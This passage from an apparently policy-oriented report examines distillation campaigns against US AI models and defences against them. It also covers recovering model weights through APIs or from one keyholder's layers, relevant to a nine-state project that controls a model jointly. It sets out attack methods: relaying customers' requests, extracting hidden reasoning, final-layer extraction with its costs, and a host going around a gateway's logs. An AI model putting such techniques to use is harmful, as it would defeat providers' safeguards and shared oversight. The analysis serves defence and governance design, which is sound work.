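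The methods changed too. In February, Anthropic could recognise a campaign because coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. By the summer, Anthropic says, Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while its customers thought they were using its Kimi model. This traffic is hard to distinguish from ordinary use because ordinary users wrote the requests.

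SenseTime got some of its material without an account, by buying transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that this trade is much harder to stop.

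OpenAI's main disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began on 1 July, reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in spikes on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but was not sure that all the operators were one actor. OpenAI did not say what share of the attempts succeeded.

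Outside researchers have confirmed at least that the weakness existed. They recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, but could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report. The Stack describes a paper by eight researchers at seven institutions suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to take reasoning from leading US models, and also implicating Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

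The broadest accusation comes from a public advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy.

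The advisory is careless in places. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released them in December 2024 and January 2025. Later updates of V3 or R1 might explain part of the list, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's supposed sources include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model, but Anthropic reported that the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests went to the Opus models. None of this disproves the accusation, but it's a reason to prefer the companies' more specific claims where they differ from the advisory.

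Some of the evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. These records establish that Chinese developers distil American models and say so openly, but they do not prove the covert campaigns, which were thousands of times larger.

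### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Tom's Hardware reports that in July Moonshot denied having created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. PC Gamer quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the White House's accusations "pure slander".

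Chinese officials were milder in private meetings with their American counterparts in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they committed to nothing concrete. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January 2026 promotes distillation for industrial uses, though the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models.

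The officials are right that the technique is standard, and Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects gives Nvidia's use of Chinese models as an example. Fortune (2026) also asked, when Anthropic made its first disclosure, where industry standard practice begins. But Nvidia used models that their developers had published, which did not require stolen credit cards, so the complaint about fake accounts holds even if distillation is standard practice.

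China's progress has other plausible explanations. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* credits Chinese companies with inventive engineering and plenty of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. It puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. One would expect a steady lag of that length whether Chinese laboratories were training on each new American model or good engineers were following published ideas with fewer chips.

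The exchange counts don't show how much the American outputs helped, either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would come to about 300 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in general training. But in the s1 experiment, a thousand well-chosen reasoning traces were enough for a large gain, and if the exchanges were used to grade answers, 150,000 grades could guide a good deal of reinforcement learning. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and a laboratory accused of theft has little reason to publish the results.

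The laboratories' actions are better evidence than anyone's statements about them. Alibaba rebuilt its access after a mass ban, and MiniMax switched to a new teacher within a day. Companies rarely go to such trouble for data that doesn't help. The published evidence supports the view that distillation matters a lot to several Chinese laboratories, but it falls well short of showing that distillation is the core of their work.

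The Straits Times presents distillation as a way to get around American chip controls, because one expensive query can yield a training example that a developer reuses many times. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that they still work because distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. Both can be right, since distilling a model takes less computing power than developing one from scratch but may still take a great deal. The founders in the nine-member example could therefore slow a distiller by limiting its chips, but not by as much as they would slow a state that had to develop its model from scratch.

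### How providers defend their models

So far, the surest defence has been to limit who can use a model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Safeguards on a public model can also deter distillers. Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

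Providers of public models start with account checks. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for its education, security-research and start-up programmes, which fraudulent accounts most often used to gain access. The three US agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole firm, because some laboratories share premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

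Bans often don't last. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

Providers therefore look for whole campaigns instead of single accounts. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and similar wording can link accounts that each look harmless, and classifiers can flag requests that seem designed to extract reasoning. Companies also share indicators, the technical traces a campaign leaves, so that one company's discovery helps the others. This matters because distillers spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies want cloud platforms and resellers to share indicators too.

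When one company strengthens its defences, distillers may just switch to another company's model. In October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its protections. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has independently published logs or training data to support it. If the nine founders' model were well ahead of every other, distillers would have no comparable alternative, and its gateway would have to withstand all their attempts.

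### What the measurements cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for how well they protect hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had generated for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Asianet Newsable reports that success fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent for reasoning generated in the current request.

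These are large improvements, if they hold up outside OpenAI's own test. To get 1,000 traces, the number used in s1, a distiller needs fewer than 2,000 attempts at a 54 per cent success rate, about 110,000 at 0.9 per cent, and half a million at 0.2 per cent. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day with Claude, so even half a million attempts would be feasible if nobody interrupted them. A low success rate helps because the distiller must make so many attempts that the provider has time to notice and ban its accounts. These rates are also averages, and a distiller would use the best attack, which succeeds more often.

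Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The percentages reflect a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens distillers extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic has confined reasoning traces more tightly to the conversations and accounts they come from, trained two classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and sped up its bans, which sometimes come within two hours of a campaign's start.

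If the same reduction applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, and the upper figure is close to the total disclosed in February. The measure also excludes ordinary answers, which are useful training material too, and Anthropic can only count extraction that it detects. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report, adds that nobody has audited the result and that a drop on Anthropic's platform doesn't show that distillers have given up or aren't using other providers.

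The defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but on a service with ten million requests a day, that could mean up to 10,000 wrongly blocked daily. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, to make repeated attempts expensive, and that it has turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic. Developers have had to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, and Anthropic warns them on a help page that one stopgap can significantly increase output tokens. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will remain effective.

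The agencies also recommend that providers secretly make their replies to suspected distillers subtly less useful for training. According to the same advisory, this method is weak because distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. It would also be awkward for an international project. An outside government that knew the founders might secretly degrade its answers would have to wonder about every reply, including those on medicine or air defence. If the founders wrongly suspected it of distillation, it would have almost no way to find out.

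### Terms of service, NSTM-4 and sanctions

Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it by contract. Their terms bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. These terms bind the customers who accepted them, but a laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor may not have done so, and the provider may not know who first collected the transcripts. Criminal law covers the use of stolen payment cards and API keys, but a prosecutor in California can do little about an operator in Shanghai.

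In White House memorandum NSTM-4 of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the administration planned to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last. He may be right about models that depend on a constant supply of new answers from American models, but a student model keeps the skills it has already learned when that supply stops.

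Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, so a listing could cut a laboratory off from advanced chips. Martindale reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Some Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

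In the nine-member example, the founders could write a ban on distillation into the access agreement and suspend any outside state that broke it. They would first have to prove the breach, and similar answers from two models don't prove that one trained on the other. Acting against the United States would be harder still, because it controls both the sanctions and the Entity List, and the other eight founders have no comparable instrument against it.

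CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction through unauthorised access to American systems for the benefit of a foreign adversary. This definition would not cover distillation by a founding state that hosts the project's model, because that state has authorised access and is not formally an adversary.

### A keyholder that hosts the model

All these defences depend on a provider that monitors its users and wants to stop distillation. A distiller that hosts the model can send requests from inside the data centre, where account checks don't apply, so it needs no account, credit card or proxy network. It also controls the machines that record its requests.

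The host may also get better training material than any customer. The model generates its reasoning trace on the host's processors before any software summarises or encrypts it. The full output probabilities are available there, while a customer could only estimate them by asking the same question many times. The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorised distillers can also train a student on the teacher's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. With this access, a host could use on-policy distillation in full.

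A host that can read the model's weights in its memory could copy them, which is quicker than distillation. Distillation becomes attractive when a trusted execution environment blocks copying but still lets outputs through. It is also easier to deny than copying, because the host could say its own engineers trained the student model from scratch.

AI companies already have trouble maintaining their protections on systems that others run. Tom's Hardware reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI still had to bring the protections on partner-hosted deployments up to the level of its own. In the virology case, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that retain no data, even after Anthropic had banned the accounts it knew about. These partners showed no sign of wanting to help anyone distil, and a host that did want to help would be harder to catch.

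Filters can also be left off for privileged users by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its blocking classifiers for biological weapons off on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. That volume was close to the total for Alibaba's entire campaign, although the filters were unrelated to distillation. An international project would have its own testers, contractors and government users, and each group would ask for exemptions from the ordinary limits.

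### Jointly run gateways

The founders could respond by using existing components to build a jointly run gateway between the model and all its users, including the host. The model would run inside a trusted execution environment and accept only requests digitally signed by the gateway. The gateway would check each request, remove reasoning traces and probabilities from the reply, count the tokens, and send a record to servers in all nine founding states. Each record would include a hash of the previous one, so nobody could delete an entry without breaking the chain.

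The host could still refuse to run the service, but it could no longer use the model in private unless it opened the protected hardware enclave. If it did, it could send requests around the gateway, and the nine logs would still match one another but omit those requests.

Speed would be a smaller problem than with secure multiparty computation. If six founders had to approve every request, each request would wait at least one long-distance round trip, or about 280 milliseconds on the figure used earlier. A person chatting with the model would barely notice, but a software agent that made 5,000 requests in sequence would lose about 23 minutes. The founders could avoid most of this delay by signing a daily allowance of, say, 500 million requests, after which the model would stop until six of them signed another.

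Loss of privacy would be a bigger drawback. Detecting distillation requires reading the requests, and a defence ministry will not want eight other governments to see its questions. A shared log that held only request counts would protect the ministry's secrets, but it would not reveal a distiller that stayed within its allowance. A classifier inside the enclave could check every request and report only suspicious ones. But at Anthropic's claimed error rate, 500 million requests a day could produce up to 500,000 false alarms daily, and the founders would have to agree on who may look at them.

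The gateway would need an exception for authorised distillation, because the project will want smaller and cheaper versions of its own model. Each approved student model would have some of the original's capability without being covered by the original's encryption. The founders could protect the student by training it in the same secure environment and encrypting its weights under the same six-of-nine key, but the smaller model would then be almost as troublesome to run as the original.

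### Output quotas

A quota limits how much any one user can collect, even when the requests look innocent. But useful access can produce about as much data as distillation needs. A ministry with 10,000 staff who each ask ten questions a day receives 100,000 answers a day. It would reach the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its R1 students in eight working days, and the 16 million exchanges reported in the February disclosure in 160. Outside states could also pool their answers, so twenty states with quotas of one million each would have 20 million.

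Finer limits would help somewhat. The founders could ration the hardest tasks, where the model's lead is largest, and allow more translation and office work. But a customer trying to copy the model's advanced programming ability would send advanced programming tasks, just like the honest software engineers the state wanted to have access.

A quota on the host would have to cover the machines' total output. If the model generates a trillion tokens a day and the host diverts 1 per cent, it gains ten billion tokens a day. In a little over three days it would have as much text as the whole February campaign produced on the assumptions above. The other founders could compare the gateway's count with the data centre's electricity use and processor hours, but both vary with prompt length and with how many requests the processors handle at once. That variation would probably hide a discrepancy of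 1 per cent.

A quota low enough to prevent distillation would also weaken the bargain in Forethought's proposal, because it would give outside states a reason to start training their own frontier models.

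## Recovering weights from API answers or from one party's share

Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, whereas parameter recovery is an attempt to get the original weights, either from the model's answers or, in a scheme that splits the model instead of a key, from one keyholder's layers. Successful recovery would do more damage than distillation because the original weights contain every ability the model has, including those the thief never asked about. Published research has not come close to recovering a frontier model's weights through an API, but a keyholder who already has some of the layers starts with a large advantage.

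Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues started this line of research in 2016, when they copied simple models through companies' prediction services. In the simplest models, each answer gives an equation in the unknown weights, so a customer with enough answers can solve for all the weights. For example, two queries are enough to recover the weights 7 and 3 in the line 7 + 3x.

### What counts as a copy

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues set out different standards for a copy in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If two models each get 80 of 100 questions right but miss different ones, they are equally accurate but agree on only 60. The strictest standard, functional equivalence, requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every input x, where f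 is the original and f̂ is the copy.

Even a functionally equivalent copy may not have the same weights as the original. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the file but not what the network computes. *SNIFF* (2020) therefore lists exact recovery of the weights as a separate goal, and notes that it is impossible for many types of network from answers alone. This does not protect the model's owners, since an equivalent model is just as useful as the original.

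A government that only wants a model's skills needs an accurate copy, but fidelity, meaning how closely the copy's answers match the original's, matters more to someone who wants to attack the original. In experiments by Jagielski and his co-authors, a functionally equivalent copy agreed with the original on every test sample, and also on inputs designed to make a model fail. An outside state with such a copy of the founders' model could use its own machines, where no founder keeps a log, to search for prompts that defeat the model's trained refusals.

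Training on answers does not produce copies this faithful. The same researchers used that method against an image model with several million weights and cut the attacker's error rate by 10 per cent, but the copy still disagreed with the original on some images. They attribute part of the gap to small random variations in the processors, which make two training runs differ even when everything else is the same. An equivalent copy therefore requires calculating the weights, and researchers have managed that for only one layer of commercial language models.

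### The final layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, took that layer from models that OpenAI was selling at the time. It turns the model's internal result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers reduce a prompt p to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g(p), and the final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W:

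z = W g(p)

Here z is the list of scores, and W has one row per token and h columns, where h is the model's width. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, so a few thousand numbers determine tens of thousands of scores.

A small example shows why this reveals the layer. Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its final layer turns the hidden state (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). The hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 2) give the scores (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0). Every other list of scores is a combination of these two. For example, the hidden state (2, 5) gives (2, 5, 7, −1), which is 2.6 times (1, 2, 3, 0) minus 0.2 times (3, 1, 4, 5). An observer who sees only the scores will notice this pattern and can conclude that the width is two.

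Writing n lists of scores side by side as the columns of a matrix Q gives Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. It can never exceed h, and with enough varied prompts it equals h.

The same lists nearly determine the final layer W. They reveal W̃ = WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The observer cannot find G from the scores, because a model with the final layer WG and the hidden state G⁻¹g(p) would give identical answers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and Carlini and his co-authors prove that W cannot be recovered exactly from the scores of a transformer with the usual residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

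Because computers round their results, the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the strength of the independent directions instead of an exact rank. They tested this on six open models with up to 65 billion weights, and on five of them the estimated width was off by at most one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. Once they had allowed for G, the recovered layer was hundreds of times closer to the real one than a random matrix would be on four of the models, and 33 to 50 times closer on the two GPT-2 models.

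Because no commercial service gave customers full lists of scores, the researchers reconstructed them from two optional API features. One returned probabilities for the most likely tokens, and the other let customers raise or lower a token's score. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
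|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. The researchers did not extract those models' final layers, to keep the weights secure, and later deleted the data they had collected. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, which Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, discovered at about the same time.

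OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss several defences. A provider could replace the setting that adjusts scores with a list of banned tokens. It could also refuse requests that both adjust scores and ask to see them, since the attack costs about ten times as much when the two can't be combined. Other options are to add noise to the scores or pad the final layer with fake dimensions, which the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide. Limiting the number of score-adjusting requests would work less well, because the provider would have to pool every user's requests to catch one customer with many accounts.

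The nine founders could avoid this attack by returning only text, with no probabilities and no way to adjust scores. Some developers use these features to keep answers in a fixed format and would miss them, but most customers would not notice. Carlini and his co-authors expect that completely hiding the scores will be difficult in the long run, because customers want them and other settings can reveal them indirectly.

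These costs are now historical, and the attack took only a small part of each model. Consider a model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192. Its final layer has

128,256 × 8,192 ≈ 1.05 billion weights,

which is 1.5 per cent of the total. G accounts for another 67 million unknown numbers, so the customer would not have even this layer in its original form. Nobody can run a language model with the other 98.5 per cent missing.

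The width of the final layer suggests how large the model is, and changes in the layer can show a customer whether the provider has retrained the model. If the host secretly swapped the agreed model for another, the scores would probably stop fitting the old final layer, and any founder with access to the scores could check for this.

### Why the other layers have stayed hidden

Researchers have almost completely recovered small networks whose neurons use ReLU, a rule that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU makes recovery easier because the network's output consists of flat pieces joined along creases, each marking where one neuron switches on. A crease's position depends on that neuron's weights, so someone who can locate enough creases can work out the weights layer by layer.

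Extraction can be extremely precise. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports some copies that match the original to within 2⁻⁴⁵, or about three parts in a hundred trillion, on all but a billionth of inputs. Deeper networks are harder to extract. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports weights that its attack could not recover even assuming perfect knowledge of all the preceding layers. Recovering some of them would have taken more queries than the budget allowed. Others were out of reach, and a larger budget did not reduce their number.

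Carlini and his co-authors give five reasons why these methods do not scale to commercial language models. A language model accepts only whole tokens, so a customer cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. Language models use smoother rules than ReLU, which leave no creases to find. They have components that the existing attacks cannot handle, such as attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. They are much larger than any network anyone has extracted. Their APIs return either numbers of limited precision or no numbers at all.

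The final layer avoids most of these problems because it is a plain multiplication at the end of the model. The layer before it is not, and the researchers saw no obvious way to recover more than the final layer. A year later, in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) still considered complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

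A state could probably buy as many answers as it would need to recover the weights. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights hold 1.12 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 could carry at most 17 bits, and ordinary text carries much less because most tokens are easy to predict. At one bit per token, a customer would need at least 1.12 trillion tokens, which would cost $28 million at the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier. That is about four times the estimate for Alibaba's reported traffic with Claude. But nobody has published a way to calculate the weights from those tokens, and the calculation might be infeasible however many tokens the customer had. Someone who found a workable method could therefore recover the weights without any change to the API.

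A host can exploit the hardware as well as the model's answers. Carlini and his co-authors cite a 2020 paper by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker on the same server as a model worked out the sizes of all its hidden layers. *SNIFF* studies what someone can learn by deliberately causing faults in the hardware. Neither attack recovered a frontier model, but both suit a host that has the machines in its own building and is trying to get around a trusted execution environment.

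### A keyholder with some of the layers

If the founders split the model, each can read its own layers and only has to replace the others to complete it. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting as a computationally light way to require every party's consent each time anyone trains or runs a model.

In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. At each training step, Alice passes the data through her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answer, and works out how to adjust his weights. He then sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers. Neither sends any weights. This method adds little computation, whereas Martic and his co-authors put the extra computation at more than 24-fold for multiparty computation and more than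 1,000-fold for homomorphic encryption at the time.

The drawback is that splitting a model gives a much weaker guarantee than secret-sharing a key. One part of a split model makes the rest easier to rebuild, while one share of a key doesn't help its holder recover the key at all.

To measure that head start, Martic and colleagues defined the model completion problem. Someone has all the training data and part of a trained model, and wants to restore the original performance. The hardness of the problem is the ratio

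hardness(α) = expected value of (retraining cost to reach level α ÷ original training cost to reach level α)

for the cheapest available method of retraining. The level α runs from 0, for an untrained model, to 1, for the original's best performance. A hardness of 1 means that the partial model is worthless to its holder, and a hardness near 0 means that splitting the model protects almost nothing.

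The researchers trained two networks that classify photographs, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three programs that learn to play video games. They then reset one layer or block of each to random values and trained them again. The table shows how much training was needed to restore full performance, as a share of the original training. Each range covers the different layers they reset, using the median result for the best method they reported.

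| Model | Task | Cost of full restoration |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | photographs | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | photographs | 34–36% |
| A3C | Atari games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, without the trained agent's experience | Atari games | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with the trained agent's experience | Atari games | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | three-dimensional games | 39–51% |

In many settings, replacing one layer took about 40 per cent of the original training. The size of the layer hardly mattered. AlexNet's first layer has 0.1 per cent of the network's weights and its largest has 65 per cent, but replacing them took a median of 39 and 41 per cent respectively. The founders therefore couldn't judge how secure a split is by counting the weights each holds.

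A thief who accepts a somewhat worse model may need far less training. Restoring ResNet50 to 90 per cent of the original's improvement took only 2 to 15 per cent of the training the original had needed to get that far, though AlexNet took half.

Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves and learns from them. After its second layer was reset, restoring full performance took 70 per cent of the original amount of training if the record was deleted, but 39 per cent if it was kept. A damaged agent plays badly, so without the record it has to rediscover good moves before it can learn from them. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a store of its successful attempts and reasoning traces, which a founder might collect simply by using the model.

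### From photographs and games to language models

The 40 per cent figure is an upper limit on how hard these cases are, because hardness is defined by the most efficient method and the researchers tried only four. They write that much faster methods probably exist. Reuel and colleagues found relatively little later work on model splitting for shared governance, so the figure is still one of the few available. It comes from systems very different from a frontier language model.

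A model with 70 billion weights is some 2,700 times larger than AlexNet, which has about 26 million. Nobody knows whether replacing a layer would still cost 40 per cent as much as training at that size. If it did, most thieves could not afford to do it for a frontier model, but a founding state with its own data centres might be able to.

Transformers have residual connections throughout, which gives some reason to expect a lower ratio. With these connections, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so later layers still get something usable when one layer is missing. ResNet50, which has residual connections, was much easier to restore to a moderate level than AlexNet, which does not have them.

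Access to data could raise or lower the ratio. The experiments gave the attacker the whole training set or a copy of the game, which a founder might not have. But a founder that can query the complete model can train on its answers, which may be better training data than the original set. Martic and his co-authors also point out that an attacker might have activations saved from when the full model was running, but they did not test this case.

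Saved activations could make a missing layer much easier to replace. A party that holds the layers on both sides of it sees the missing layer's inputs and outputs, and can train a replacement to reproduce them without inferring what the layer did from the model's final answers. This should take far less compute than the retraining in the experiments, though the amount needed for a large language model would have to be measured.

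The final layer would be an especially poor one to withhold. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021), cited by Carlini and his co-authors, recovered a private final layer that sat on top of a publicly available model. Someone who knows the hidden states as well as the scores is no longer hindered by the unknown matrix G. In the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the owner kept both the first and the last layers. An owner who copied that design would have to keep more than the final multiplication to get much protection.

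### A six-of-nine rule made of layers

Splitting is even weaker when the founders want a quorum instead of unanimity. If each of the nine held a separate ninth of the model, any one of them could stop it from running. To let any six run it, the founders would have to hold overlapping parts, arranged so that any six together have every part but any five lack at least one.

This requires at least 126 parts. Any five founders must lack a part, since they must not be able to run the model. Two different groups of five cannot lack the same part, because together they include at least six founders, who must be able to run it. Nine founders can form 126 groups of five, so each group needs its own missing part, which the four founders outside the group hold. Each founder then holds 56 of the 126 parts, or about 44 per cent of the weights if the parts are equal in size, all in readable form.

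Five founders acting together would lack just one part of the model. If the model had 70 billion weights, the missing part would be about 560 million weights, or 0.8 per cent of the total, less than one layer in a typical model of that size. The founders could also have saved the activations entering and leaving the missing part. If the weights were instead encrypted with a key split by Shamir's scheme, the same five founders would have the encrypted file but no information about the key.

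The experiments by Martic and his co-authors are a better guide to this situation than to that of a single founder, because they also removed one small piece and left the rest intact. The five founders would probably need well under 40 per cent of the original training to repair the model. A six-of-nine rule built from readable layers would therefore work much like a five-of-nine rule, except that the five would have to do this retraining first.

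### Weights that stop fitting together

A party that is supposed to hold only one part of a model could collect the others over time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research (2025) try to prevent this by constantly changing the parts, so that pieces from different times no longer fit together. They have in mind volunteer networks where thousands of participants contribute computers, train a model together and share the income from it. That arrangement fails if a participant can collect the whole model by repeatedly leaving, rejoining under another name and receiving a different part.

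Suppose one stage of a model has a single weight, 6, and the next has a single weight, 2, so that together they multiply an input by 12. The participant running the earlier stage picks a random number, 3, and changes its weight from 6 to 18. The participant running the later stage divides by 3, changing its weight from 2 to 2/3. The product is still 12, and both delete the 3. Later they repeat this with 5, and the weights become 90 and 2/15. A thief who copied the earlier stage before this second change and the later stage after it has 18 and 2/15, which multiply to 2.4 instead of 12.

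In a real model, the participants use a random matrix T in place of the number. The earlier stage multiplies its outgoing weights by T, and the later one multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse, T⁻¹. For a model of width 2,048, T has 4.2 million entries. Long and colleagues mostly use orthogonal matrices, which keep rounding errors small because they rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them.

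Residual connections, which make a missing layer easier to replace, are useful here. They tie the changes at one end of a stage to those at the other, so a thief has to collect every stage within three consecutive steps. The chance of managing this over N steps is roughly

(N − 2)(3pR)^S

where p is the thief's share of the computers, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. With 0.1 per cent of the computers, ten copies and ten stages, it is about 6 in 10 billion after a million steps. Without the changing matrices, the thief would be almost certain to succeed.

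The researchers tested the method on Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were practically the same as before, provided that the participants kept a high-precision copy of the weights on disk. Without that copy, rounding errors in the lower-precision formats common in practice built up until the models were unusable. A change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response times, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to memory use. In training runs with three sizes of GPT-2, the changes left the final error almost identical and added 1.6 per cent to the time.

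Long and his co-authors also tried to repair a stolen set of mismatched layers. Stitched together, the layers of the Llama model did no better than a randomly initialised network. Fine-tuning them to a modest standard took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model to the same standard from scratch. They argue that even 10 per cent would probably be too much for attackers in a volunteer network. A founding state, however, could have far more computing power.

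A faster attack is possible in principle if the thief sees the same input pass through the model at both times. From the two sets of activations, the thief can work out the combined effect of all the changes in between and then fit the layers together with almost no further work. The researchers consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but they tested the method only in simulations on a single machine and did not examine leaks through timing or memory.

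Similar methods have a poor record. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports an attack that undid one scheme for disguising weights, on models with up to 13 billion weights, for at most $0.22. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack that defeats earlier lightweight disguises and a new disguise that withstands it. The paper claims security only against that attack in the configuration tested. In both cases the attacker holds the full set of disguised weights, which makes the attack easier than it would be with pieces from different times. Even so, treating resistance to a few known attacks as a guarantee would be unwise.

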